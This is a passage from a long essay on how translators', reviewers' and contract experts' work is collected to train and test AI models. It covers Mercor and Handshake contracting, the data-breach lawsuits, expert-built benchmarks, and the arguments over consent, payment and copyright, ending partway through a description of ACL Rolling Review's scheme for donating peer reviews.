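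Contractors know that they may be training a replacement. Katie Williams, who has a background in news and social media marketing and rates videos for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal that she had joked with friends about "training AI to take my job someday". People may take the work anyway because they need the income or expect that someone else would do it if they refused. One contractor's refusal has practically no effect on the outcome, so taking the job is weak evidence of approval.

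Since mid-2026 Mercor has been looking for customers beyond the AI labs. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that the money will help Mercor bring its services to ordinary companies. According to the article, Mercor builds private tests from each company's own work, then trains models to do better on them. The employer decides what to share, so this work is close to training on employees' records. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. An expert who joined to help one lab can't assume that later projects will serve the same kind of customer.

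### Files from earlier jobs

Writing a realistic task from scratch takes time, and many experts already have realistic material on their computers. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI, working with Handshake, had asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. OpenAI wanted the actual document, spreadsheet, presentation or code repository, not a summary, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. It asked contractors to pair each file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and to prefer work that had taken hours or days.

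OpenAI told the contractors to remove personal information, proprietary data and unpublished business information first, and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool called Superstar Scrubbing. The contractors had to judge what was confidential. Lawyers who commented on the report warned that this put a lot of trust in each contractor's judgment, and that cleaning could miss information buried in code or in a file's context.

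In a hypothetical case, a former bank analyst uploads a spreadsheet that values a company for sale. The analyst built it with two colleagues, using figures the client gave the bank in confidence. The analyst's agreement with Handshake can cover only the rights the analyst holds, which may well be none, since employers usually own what employees produce at work. The bank, the client and the colleagues have signed nothing and probably don't know about the upload, so they can't refuse it, limit its purpose or withdraw the file later.

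The agreement might contain a promise that the analyst has the right to share the file. If that is false, the promise helps settle who pays for the damage, but it doesn't create the bank's permission. Removing names doesn't create it either. The formulas still contain the bank's method for valuing a company, which is probably what a developer most wants a model to learn.

The recruiters have also offered to buy such material. *How Stealing Does Look Like*, a Law in Action blog post that reproduces parts of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Mercor approached people on LinkedIn about buying their earlier work, and they replied that they did not own the rights. Handshake's co-founder Garrett Lord advertised for company codebases and internal databases, adding that "we anonymize everything". A company can consent to selling its own codebase, but the clients and employees whose data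 the code contains would have no say.

Foody said Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from a former workplace, but conceded that "there are things that happen", according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Some contractors still hold their day jobs. Mercor's rule is stricter than the instructions OpenAI gave through Handshake, but it must be very difficult to enforce when tens of thousands of people are writing tasks from memory and old files.

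Graders can also handle other people's material. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI pays contractors to read users' chats and rate the replies. An automatic filter first removes personal information, though OpenAI acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Contractors don't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. When 404 Media, which broke the story, asked where OpenAI tells users about human readers, OpenAI pointed to a help page, but only after the story was published. The graders have agreed to this work, but many of the people who wrote the conversations probably don't know about it.

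### The lawsuits against Mercor

A security breach in March 2026 led contractors to sue Mercor, and one of the suits makes similar claims about employers' data. Attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source program that Mercor used, and reportedly took up to four terabytes of data. In April, HR Dive counted at least four class-action suits in the federal court for Northern California. By 22 April there were at least seven suits in all, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026).

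Ananthula v. Mercor, filed on 21 April, is the case that bears most on expert work. One plaintiff, Thitipun Srinarmwong, alleges that Mercor's project managers and reviewers encouraged contractors to use real data from their firms as long as they redacted or slightly changed the source. When Srinarmwong wrote more cautiously to protect confidential information, reviewers allegedly criticized the work as too short and vague. Another plaintiff, David Bevvino-Berv, who used to work at Goldman Sachs, claims to have seen financial models on the platform that looked like other companies' property.

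If Srinarmwong is right, the contractors were under pressure to disclose information they were supposed to remove. The allegation is plausible, because the details that make a task useful can also identify a client. But a plaintiff's account of some reviewers doesn't establish that the company had such a policy.

The complaint also concerns the contractors' own data. Bevvino-Berv alleges that Insightful, the monitoring software Mercor required, recorded activity in around 240 applications, including a bank account and health insurance portals, without a clear warning that it would capture anything outside Mercor's projects. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm, Hausfeld, also lists recorded interviews, facial biometric data and background checks as exposed. The software allegedly took screenshots, so the breach may also have exposed documents belonging to contractors'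 other employers.

Mercor strongly disputes what it calls speculative claims and has described the effect of the breach as "very limited". Meta paused its work with the company, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers.

In a separate suit, White v. Mercor, filed in Texas on 8 May, the plaintiff alleges that the company misclassifies more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Employee status would affect the workers' bargaining position as well as their pay, because US law gives employees organizing rights that independent contractors lack.

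These claims remain allegations. Sacra's profile of Mercor, which estimates the company's revenue up to the end of October 2026, lists the breach suits as a business risk and reports no outcome. Many contractors may never get a court hearing. ClaimsHero's *mercor data breach claim*, a law firm's page seeking clients, cites an arbitration clause in Mercor's worker agreement and invites people to bring individual claims under it.

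### Tests built from professional work

Developers also use tasks written by experts to measure how close models are to doing a job. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The professionals who wrote them had 14 years of experience on average. They based the tasks on real work products and supplied a request, any reference files and a finished deliverable for each one. Other experts then reviewed the tasks over several rounds.

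Professionals from the same occupation graded each model by comparing its deliverable with the human one, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. The graders decide only which deliverable is better, as in a preference pair, so their verdicts would also work as a training signal for alignment.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built their *Remote Labor Index* from 240 whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation and game development, which together represent more than 6,000 hours of paid work. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable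 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In a little over a year, agents went from failing nearly all of these projects to completing about two in five to a professional standard. The index does not test how an agent deals with a client who changes their mind halfway through, and it covers only work that can be delivered as files. But most freelance work, including translation, can be delivered that way, so experts have good reason to worry about training a replacement.

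Mercor publishes its own tests, called APEX, which are scored using experts' rubrics. Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 cases of Mercor's data came first in the corporate law part of one APEX test, solving 26.6% of tasks on the first attempt. Mercor both sold the training data and wrote the test, so the result may partly reflect how similar the two are. Still, it shows that a developer can get a measurable gain from a fairly small number of expert cases.

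The tests cover the economy unevenly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 US occupations, of which only 208 have at least one task with five or more benchmark prompts. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and five of the seven in law, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor has an interest in finding gaps because it sells the work that would fill them.

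The same task and rubric can be used to test a model or to train one. OpenAI's document for contractors mentioned measuring models, while Wired's account covered both uses. An expert who is told only that the work will go into a test therefore knows about one possible use and usually has no way to find out about the other.

### Peer reviewers and code reviewers

Other experts make the same kind of judgments without being hired to train AI. A scholar who reviews a paper for a conference, usually without pay, describes its faults and scores it to help the organizers decide whether to accept it. An AI developer can treat the paper as an input and the scored review as an expert's response to it.

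Kang and colleagues (2018) assembled the first large public collection of peer reviews, with about 10,800 reviews, in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*. They asked authors and reviewers at two language-technology conferences to opt in, which produced 314 reviews. They copied the other 97% from two machine learning conferences that had already put their reviews online. Some later projects also asked people, by inviting reviewers to donate their reviews.

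Six years later, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) trained an open model with eight billion parameters on 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences. The resulting model, *OpenReviewer*, writes a full review of a new paper, including scores. ICLR is one of the conferences that publish reviews, and its reviewers know that strangers will be able to read what they write under a pseudonymous label. But publishing a review serves a different purpose from training a model to write reviews. Anonymity protects the reviewers from embarrassment but gives them no control over this use, because the training doesn't depend on their names.

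Code review gives AI developers even richer data than corrected machine translations, because it includes a written explanation as well as the versions before and after correction. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague comments on what is wrong with it, and the programmer submits a corrected version. Microsoft researchers collected such exchanges in nine programming languages from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022). They trained a model to predict whether a change needs a comment, write the comment and revise the code accordingly.

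The GitHub reviewers were writing to a colleague about a piece of code. They knew their comments were public, but reviewers are not ordinarily asked about training when they review a change. Google has also trained a model on its own engineers' reviews to suggest the edits reviewers ask for. Those reviewers are employees and their comments were never public, so Google could decide for them. Both groups are in much the same position as translators under the reuse route, except that peer reviewers usually were not paid.

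### Dismissals of raters in 2025

Raters hired specifically to train a model have not had much job security. Bansal (2025) reported in the Wired article *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* that the contractor GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people in at least two rounds in August 2025. They had been rating and rewriting answers for Google's Gemini and AI Overviews. Many of the "super raters" had a master's degree or a doctorate. Those whom GlobalLogic employed directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those doing the same work through other contractors earned $18 to $22.

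One dismissed rater who asked why was told that the project was ramping down. Some workers believed that the company was punishing them for protesting about pay and conditions, and two filed complaints with the US labor board. Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. Internal documents seen by Wired indicated that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. If so, these experts were training their replacement, although the documents don't show that the system caused the layoffs.

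xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, dismissed at least 500 people from its annotation team in September 2025, about a third of the total. According to emails seen by Business Insider, the company was cutting back on generalist tutors and giving priority to specialists. It announced that it would expand the specialist team tenfold, in fields such as medicine, finance and science.

xAI's explanation fits the growth of Mercor and Handshake, which sell specialist judgment. As models improve, a developer has less use for a rater who can tell a clear answer from a muddled one and more use for one who can find a mistake in a valuation. Specialists are therefore in demand for now, but they are working under the same kind of short contract as the generalists who lost their jobs.

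## The case that the work is paid for and free to learn from

Experts who work through Mercor or Handshake agreed to train a model, but nobody asked most of the translators, reviewers and programmers whose existing work was used to train one. Many clients, developers and lawmakers think nobody had to ask. They give five main reasons, though few rely on all five. Clients tend to argue that they paid for the work, while developers who never paid the expert point to how models learn.

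| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A buyer may use a purchase in any way the seller did not rule out. The client bought the translation, and the translator ruled nothing out. | The client may train a model on it without asking or paying again. |
| Apprentice | Anyone may learn from a text without taking its wording. A model learns patterns from texts and does not hand out the texts. | Training needs no more permission than reading does. |
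| Small share | A developer owes people only for contributions that make a difference. One person's work makes no noticeable difference to a large model. | The developer owes that person nothing. |
| Public benefit | Cheap translation helps people who would otherwise go without. A duty to ask every contributor would make it scarcer or worse. | Developers should be free to train without asking. |
| Willing contractor | People who knowingly accept a job at an agreed price have consented to it. Hired experts know they are training AI, and many earn good money. | Nobody owes them anything more. |

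### The client already paid

Yamada, who rejects this view, writes that clients who pay for a translation tend to assume they own it in every form, from the printed page to the data file for a translation memory. Yamada's source is an account of translation at Eastman Kodak from 2000, so the assumption is much older than today's language models. The European Commission has formalized it by requiring contractors to sign over their rights.

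The view is plausible. A company that buys a translated manual may print it, post it online and adapt it for next year's product without asking the translator. Translators have also known for decades that clients store their sentences for reuse. Training a model is another use of the same file.

Yamada objects that the client reads too much into the fee by treating a price agreed for one translation as if it also covered later reuse, machine learning and the extraction of the translator's style. A translator who charged €300 for a manual in 2010 was probably thinking of two or three days' work. Neither side had in mind a system that would translate the next manual by itself, so it is odd to claim that they agreed on a price for one.

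Clients can reply that every sale carries unforeseen gains and losses. Someone who sells a field can't ask for more money when the town grows around it, just as the buyer can't ask for a refund when it floods. A translator who signs a contract today can also hardly call AI training unforeseen. This reply works well for recent contracts that transfer all rights, but much less well for old ones that never mentioned data. The comparison is also imperfect, because the buyer of a field doesn't normally use it to compete with the seller, as a client who trains AI on a translator's work may do.

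The argument also covers only the client or agency that paid for a translation, not a developer that copied it from a website.

### A model learns as an apprentice does

Developers have made their case most fully in court. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books, and Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) starts from the premise that "anyone can read and learn from a book without permission". On this view, it doesn't matter whether the reader bought the book new or found it on a park bench, although the author earns nothing in the second case. Meta admits that it copied whole books, but says it made the copies to extract information about how people use words, which no author owns.

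OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), a response to the British government, likewise states that the company's models make predictions from patterns and do not store the works they learn from. *Permission to learn*, a column for the British think tank Onward, adds that such learning does not replace the original works.

Training a model on a translator's work is similar to a junior translator learning from a senior colleague's files. A junior who learns from those files that "actuellement" means "currently" may use that knowledge for every later client, and nobody thinks the junior owes the senior a fee. The comparison is slightly too favourable to model training, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the translator's exact words. After millions of examples, the model has usually learned a general skill rather than stored a copy, but it learns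 that skill through imitation.

The main objection is scale. In June 2025 a federal judge in California compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the two "not remotely" alike, because a single person can use a model to produce countless competing works (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025). Chhabria still ruled for Meta, since the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence of harm from such competition. An apprentice trains for years and then serves a limited number of clients, whereas eTranslation handles hundreds of millions of pages a year.

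Defenders can answer that scale changes the amount of competition, not whether the learner took anything. A popular teacher may also train hundreds of people who will compete with working translators. Meta argued that writing a competing work is legally different from supplying a substitute, and that nobody had shown a single reader using Llama in place of the authors' books.

This answer suits novels better than translations. Meta could stress that Llama helps people plan their day or summarize a meeting, and people don't buy novels for those purposes. A translation system trained on translations does the same job as the people who wrote them, often for the same clients. The apprentice argument may still establish that training takes nothing a translator owns, but it doesn't rule out that training leaves the translator worse off.

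Japan has built a similar idea into its copyright law. Ueno, in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, explains that Article 30-4 permits uses whose purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments in a work, and lists data analysis as an example. Rights holders cannot opt out, although the rule excludes uses that would unreasonably harm their interests. *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, on the law firm blog STORIA, explains the reasoning behind the rule. People pay to enjoy watching or listening to a work, so its economic value lies in that enjoyment, and a computer that analyses the work does not use up any of that value.

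The official reasons for the 2018 amendment were more practical. According to *Copyright System in Japan*, an overview by the Japanese copyright information centre CRIC, new services based on AI and big data needed to use copyrighted works. Legislators kept the wording fairly abstract so that it would also cover future uses, as long as these did not damage the market for the works.

Japanese newspaper publishers are among the critics. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *Copyright infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works* (2025) quotes their concern that creators cannot benefit from the value of AI learning and may be unable to afford to keep creating. Yamada calls the process "appropriation without consumption", because a developer can extract the value of a translation without anyone reading it.

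The enjoyment theory seems to fit commercial translators poorly. They rarely earn anything when people read their old work, and depend on clients needing the next translation. OpenAI responds to critics of permissive rules that Japan's music and animation industries have kept growing since the exception took effect in 2019. But those industries sell enjoyment, so the theory would predict their growth, and we can learn very little about translators from it.

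### One person's share is tiny

Meta maintains that any single book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution" to a model's performance. A rough calculation for a translator supports the point. If a translator delivers 20 million tokens over a career, that is equal to 0.02% of the 100 billion tokens in Euramis and 0.0002% of a ten-trillion-token training set, which is too little for any test to detect its absence.

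Meta also argues that licensing enough text for Llama 3 would have taken tens of thousands of agreements and years or even decades of negotiation. Nobody will sign a contract that costs more to negotiate than the work is worth as training data, so Meta concludes that no real market for such licences can form.

But the same reasoning applies to every contributor, so a developer would owe nothing for the entire collection, even though the model could not exist without it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California saw no reason why developers could not license works in bulk if each was worth little by itself. Meta's staff had described books as the best resource they could think of, and the company had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

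Not every contributor's share is tiny. Developers use trillions of tokens in the early stages of training, but far fewer when they adjust a model for a particular job. Amazon's improvement in Hindi came from about 24,000 post-edits. If twenty people had made them, each would have supplied 5% of the data on average. The argument is therefore much stronger for one novelist among millions of authors than for a post-editor whose corrections shape one company's system.

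Developers can reply that even if the work is valuable as a whole, each author's share would be small. A fund of $100 million split equally among a million authors would pay each of them $100, before deducting the cost of finding them. That is a serious practical problem, but it is a reason to look for a cheap way to pay large groups rather than to pay nobody.

OpenAI opposes collective licensing too. It told the British government not to encourage it, arguing that having to secure permission in advance would slow development and limit access to data. Meta holds that individual deals are impossible, so the two companies' positions together leave most contributors with no way to be paid.

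OpenAI responds that developers should train on lawfully obtained copies, which can bring rights holders some income, and that AI companies already pay for archives and other material they can't find on the open market. This may help a publisher with books to sell or an archive to license, but a freelance translator who has handed over both the file and the rights has nothing left to sell.

### Translation helps people who would otherwise go without

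Even Yamada accepts that machine translation has benefited the public in health care, disaster response, education and support for migrants and refugees. A patient who does not speak the doctor's language may have no interpreter, especially at night or if the patient's language is uncommon. Meta AI estimates that billions of people cannot use digital content in their preferred language.

Meta's translation project is perhaps the best example of what developers can do about this. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that translates between 202 languages, many of which had fewer than a million publicly available sentence pairs. It scored 44% higher than the previous best system on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Meta released the models, test data and code, and used the system to help Wikipedia editors write articles in languages that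 other translation tools did not support.

The team also interviewed 44 speakers of 36 such languages. More than half worried that their languages could become endangered without sustained efforts to promote their use. One Igbo speaker hoped that better machine translation would let more people produce cultural knowledge in Igbo. Most of the interviewees were immigrants in the United States or Europe, and 17 worked in technology, so their views may differ from those of speakers in their home countries. Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (2026) has since expanded coverage to 1,600 languages, but most of the world's 7,000 are still left out.

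These benefits are a good reason to build translation systems, but they do not settle who should bear the cost. Hospitals also benefit the public, and they pay their nurses. Yamada likewise argues that a useful result does not make translators' labour free. No Language Left Behind relied partly on new work by professionals, including starter translations in 39 languages, and partly on sentence pairs that Meta had collected from the web. A developer can evidently commission some of what it needs without giving up its public purpose.

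Yamada also distinguishes open models from proprietary ones. Translators whose work trains a model that anyone may download contribute to something like a common resource. If a company charges for access to the model, the translators' work becomes the company's private capital. Meta's project doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the company gave away the models but also applied the techniques to Facebook and Instagram, as Meta AI's *No Language Left Behind* mentions.

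Developers reply that having to ask permission would reduce the benefits. OpenAI lists language translation among the tools that an opt-out system would hold back, and warns that only the richest companies, which already own a lot of data, could then train advanced models. Meta told the court that having to pay for copyrighted text would badly harm the public interest. Judge Chhabria called the idea that having to pay would stop the technology "nonsense", since developers could buy licences.

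The developers' concern is more reasonable for small languages, where one large refusal could remove much of the available text and few customers would pay for the result. But small languages also have fewer professional translators, who should be easier to find and ask. For commercial translation between languages like English and German, the public-benefit argument gives developers little reason not to pay.

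### The experts accepted the job

Commissioned experts come closest to full consent, since they know what the work is for and can turn it down. Many also earn good money for work they can do at home in the evening.

This also explains why a developer might pay a lawyer to write new memos but refuse to pay writers for old books. Meta says developers sometimes buy access to curated or unpublished data even when copyright does not require a licence, and its economic expert cited a deal for legal opinions already in the public domain. On this view, the developer pays the lawyer for work and access, and a writer whose book is already published has neither to sell.

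The argument is weakest in calling the experts "willing", because a translator who has lost half their clients may have to take a grading job that a busier one could turn down. We also can't judge the choice translators face by what finance experts are paid, since Mercor advertised only a small fraction of that rate for bilingual work.

Defenders reply that most people work because they need money, and we do not usually treat their contracts as invalid for that reason. They add that forbidding the grading job to protect the translator would leave the translator even worse off.

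That reply seems right about the job itself. It is less persuasive if the developer helped cause the shortage of other work, for instance by training a translation system on the same people's earlier translations without paying them. The developer would then be citing their choice to take the job as proof of consent, after helping to reduce their alternatives. How often this happens depends on how much AI has reduced the demand for translators.

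Each contractor can also consent only for themselves, and not for the colleagues whose jobs the model may later affect.

### How far each argument reaches

The apprentice and public-benefit arguments concern training in general, so they apply to reuse, commission and recording. The small-share argument can also apply to all three, but it is weaker when a developer trains on the work of a few people, as often happens with commissioned experts. The purchase argument is about reuse, and helps only the client or agency that paid. The willing-contractor argument applies only to commission.

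Recording has the weakest support. An employer can claim to have paid, through wages, for everything an employee wrote at work, but not for what clients and suppliers wrote back. The apprentice argument also gives little support, because Meta's examples are published books, which any reader can pick up, while an apprentice has no general right to read a company's emails or its unpublished translation memories. OpenAI itself suggested limiting training to lawfully obtained copies, a condition that Ueno notes is missing from the Japanese rule. Someone can therefore accept that learning from a text is free and still object to how the developer obtained it.

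## The case that the expert's permission is needed

Translators' associations object to how developers obtain translations and what they do with them. The associations agree that someone should ask the translator first, but disagree on what should happen when the translator has given no answer.

The European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL) takes the strictest position. In its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2023), it wrote that authors should always negotiate a transfer of their work for AI training "as an opt-in clause", so developers could not use the work unless the author agreed. Two British bodies, the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) and the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), took a milder position in a joint response to their government on 25 February 2025. In ITI's *Copyright and AI consultation* (2025), they call training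 on professional translations without consent "a serious concern". They ask developers to disclose where their multilingual data come from, and want a standard way to mark a translation as "not available" for training. Such marking is closer to an opt-out, since developers could presumably still use unmarked files.

In April 2024 Alison Rodriguez, president of the International Federation of Translators (FIT), which brings together associations from around the world, spoke of "unrestricted use of our work to train AI" (FIT, *Strengthening International Partnerships*). FIT published a position paper on machine translation in June 2025 (FIT, *Position and Discussion Papers*), and Yamada writes that its core concerns include the lack of consent and pay. *Literary Translators' concerns now addressed in ATA's AI Task Force statement* (Fairweather-Vega, 2025) reports that the American Translators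 Association published a statement on AI without consulting any literary translators. In August 2025 the association added literary translators' warning that AI systems may put protected work to uses "for which it is not licensed or intended". The American Literary Translators Association announced on 18 November 2026 that it had joined a court brief supporting authors who are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. It joined mainly on the ground that AI threatens translators' livelihoods.

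The literary associations are generally stricter, probably because book translators more often keep their copyright. A right to refuse is worth less to a commercial translator who has already signed over all rights to the work.

Wanting to be asked for permission is also different from wanting to refuse. In its *DSM Directive Survey* (2026), the European Writers' Council, a federation whose member organizations represent 250,000 book authors, told the European Commission that "all authors want to opt out". But British authors surveyed by ALCS, a society that collects fees for writers, were not necessarily against training, provided that they had given permission (91%), received fair pay (96%) and got credit (87%), according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. ALCS has an interest in this result because it would benefit from a licensing scheme, but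 the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that every author wants to refuse.

### Agreeing to one use and getting another

Supporters of permission argue that when people agree to a use, the purpose is part of what they agree to. A patient who gives blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to let the laboratory use it for something else, even if the patient loses nothing by it. Similarly, they argue, a translator who handed over a translation memory in 2005 may have accepted that colleagues would reuse the sentences, but could not have considered a use that nobody had described.

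The European Writers' Council says that no contract signed before 2021 mentions text and data mining (the computer analysis of large collections of works), and that some publishers began adding opt-outs in 2023. The claim is plausible, although nobody can have checked every contract in 34 countries. In a joint statement reported by Cineuropa, creators' federations, including translators', similarly argue that the exception for text and data mining in EU law "was not conceived with large-scale generative AI models in mind".

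Clients answer that the buyer normally keeps any unforeseen gain, as when a field rises in value after a sale. This is less obvious for creative work. A publisher that buys the right to print a novel does not usually get the film rights, because such contracts tend to list the uses they cover. But many commercial translation contracts transfer all rights without a list, which is much more like selling a field.

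The argument also depends on when the expert did the work. A translator working for the EU in 2010 could have known that the Commission allowed others to train machine translation systems on its published translations, but could hardly have expected a chatbot that writes computer code. The argument is therefore strongest when a developer uses old translations to train a general model, and weaker when an agency uses recent ones to train a translation engine. Someone who knowingly signs a clear training clause today can't make this argument, though they may still object that they had no real choice.

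### A tie that outlasts the sale

Many countries' copyright laws let authors demand credit for a work, and object if someone distorts it, even after they have sold the right to publish it. Supporters of permission think translators keep a similar moral claim to a translation when it becomes training data. ALTA's executive director, Katrine Øgaard Jensen, stresses that translators constantly make creative choices and that translations are original works. ITI and CIOL want translators to still be credited after their work is used for training. Yamada writes that translators fear "a strange form of immortality", in which their labour remains in the model without their name, rights or pay.

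A translator's tie to their work matters most when they care about its purpose. Suppose someone translates refugees' testimonies for a charity at a reduced fee, and a company later uses the translations to train a system that screens asylum claims. The translator has lost no income and might not want a share of the company's profits. If they object to how their work was used, only a chance to refuse would address the objection, so payment can't replace permission here.

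Such a tie to three hundred refrigerator manuals is much harder to claim. The translator's name was never on them, and a reviser and the client may have rewritten half the sentences. Attribution is also difficult when a model has learned from millions of sentences, because nobody can tell whose work produced a particular output. A developer could at most name the contributors to a dataset, if it knew who they were. The moral tie therefore supports credit where feasible and a right to refuse objectionable uses, but is a weak basis for a veto over all analysis.

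### Helping to build a competitor

Yamada's sharpest complaint is that translators are losing work to an AI "trained on their own past labour". Publishers are using AI to replace some translators. In January 2026 Harlequin's French division stopped using many of its translators and turned to AI tools and freelance post-editors, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*. But this does not show that the tools were trained on the work of Harlequin's own translators, and the complaint depends on that link.

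Even where the link exists, individual permission gives little protection against competition. A translator who refuses will still compete with a system trained on everyone else's work. Only a large group could withhold enough data to hinder a developer, and even that might fail in widely spoken languages, where AI can produce much of the training data.

Requiring permission protects people from contributing against their will. A baker has to put up with a rival across the street but does not have to hand over the recipes, even if the rival could get similar ones elsewhere. This is a good reason to ask the translator's permission, although asking will not save the translator's market.

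### Is "appropriation without consumption" a wrong?

Yamada's phrase describes how training can take value from a translation without anyone reading it. Copyright developed around copies that people read, watch or buy. It protects a translator's wording, but not style, consistent terminology, knowledge of a field or a feel for ambiguity, which are most of what a client pays a good translator for. A model learns from these things. Under the Japanese exception, it even counts in the developer's favour that no one reads the translation.

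This description is fairly accurate. In the SAP experiment, the model acquired the editors' judgment about terms without anyone reading their sentences for their content.

Extracting value from experts' work without reading it can't be enough to make a use wrong. A lexicographer might use software to count how translators have rendered "actuellement" in ten thousand documents, then sell a dictionary based on the results. The lexicographer would have taken value from the translators' choices without paying them, but few people would object.

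The case changes if the documents were confidential, if the lexicographer sells finished translations to the same clients, or if all ten thousand came from one translator whose style the product imitates. Each change adds a familiar objection, such as breach of confidence or harm to someone's livelihood. Yamada notes that even Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs cites large-scale training on one creator's works, with outputs that imitate the creator's style, as a typical example of unreasonable harm under the exception.

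Yamada could reply that the dictionary is a poor comparison because the value taken is the translator's next job. But that is an objection to building a competitor, and it would be just as strong if the developer had read every word. "Appropriation" also assumes that the judgment belonged to the translator, which the two sides dispute. The phrase is best understood as a name for a new kind of use that copyright law, which focuses on copies and readers, handles badly. Whether a given case is wrong depends on how the developer got the text, what it promised and what it built.

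### Clauses limited to a purpose

The simplest place to ask for permission is the contract. Guidance that CEATL (2024) collected from its member associations recommends a clause that bars machine learning on the text and forbids AI use without the translator's consent. Yamada proposes standard contracts that state the specific purposes the translator consents to, the scope of reuse, and the pay.

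For example, a translator's contract could say: "The client may store this translation and reuse its sentences in later translations. Training or testing an AI system on it requires the translator's written consent, given separately for each system." The client could still use ordinary translation memory. The translator could also let the client train its own engine without allowing it to sell the files to a developer.

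The clause binds only the people who sign it, and translation work often passes through several companies. *Whistleblowing on AI*, a conference abstract on French translators' activism, describes freelancers who work at the end of a chain of subcontractors and whose contracts often require them to give up all their rights. If the agency has promised its client unrestricted use, it can't honour the translator's clause without changing the client's contract. It may instead hire a translator who doesn't ask for the clause. The clause is therefore most realistic for book translators, who often deal directly with a publisher, and for translators working in languages that few others offer. If it became part of an industry standard, translators wouldn't have to ask for it individually.

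The translator's permission may also not be enough. As ITI and CIOL point out, legal translations often contain privileged information, and medical translations often contain patient data. The translator can't release either, so the client, and sometimes the patient, would have to agree too.

For old archives, it is too late to add a clause to the contract. Companies have usually stripped the translators' names from the files, and some of the translators will have retired or died. A strict opt-in rule would keep all this material out of training, leaving little text for some small languages. Treating missing people as if they had agreed would make permission meaningless for them. Moorkens and Lewis (2019), in *Research Questions and a Proposal for the Future Governance of Translation Data*, suggest managing translation data as a shared resource with its own rules. Something like this seems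 unavoidable when nobody can find the translators, but it would be a substitute for their consent. It also wouldn't excuse companies from asking the people who are delivering work now.

### Notices that travel with the file

EU law gives rights holders a text and data mining opt-out, which means they can reserve a work from commercial computer analysis by a machine-readable notice. The European Writers' Council lists several ways to make such a reservation:

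- A robots.txt file on a website lists pages that automated crawlers should not collect. It works only for text with a web address, so it is useless for a translation that an agency passes on privately.
- Metadata inside a file can state that training is not allowed, but anyone who converts or copies the text can lose or delete it.
- The TDM Reservation Protocol gives publishers a common format for their reservations.
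- The International Standard Content Code (ISCC) identifies a text by a code computed from its content. An author can register a reservation under the code, and a developer can find it even if the file's metadata is gone.

Yamada wants translators to attach such a notice to every delivery. The ISCC seems the most robust of the four, and authors can use it as soon as they finish a manuscript, without waiting for a publisher. But a translation memory breaks a text into sentences and mixes them with sentences from other jobs, so a code for the whole document would probably no longer match.

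The European Writers' Council argues convincingly that a developer can nearly always take another copy of a book that has no opt-out notice, especially if the book is from before 2021. The Council also claims that developers ignore all opt-outs by European writers and translators, but it can't know this. It says in the same response that authors "do not know at all" whether anyone respects their opt-outs, because developers do not disclose which titles they used.

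Even a perfect notice would not satisfy CEATL, since a translator who has never heard of the system would count as willing.

### How peer reviewers give permission

Computational linguists have built one of the few working systems that get experts' consent before collecting their work. ACL Rolling Review handles peer review for the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Yes-Yes-Yes* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022) describes how ACL Rolling Review began collecting reviews only from people who had agreed to donate them. Dycke and colleagues noted that earlier research relied almost entirely on reviews from two machine learning conferences, neither of which stated whether the reviewers had consented.

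The original scheme had three steps:

1. The reviewer decides whether to donate all their reports from one round of reviewing. If they do nothing, the organizers collect nothing. Donors sign a licence and stay anonymous unless they ask for credit, and the form warns them that software might identify them by their writing.
2. The editors decide whether to accept the paper. Reviews of rejected papers stay private because they could give away unpublished ideas.
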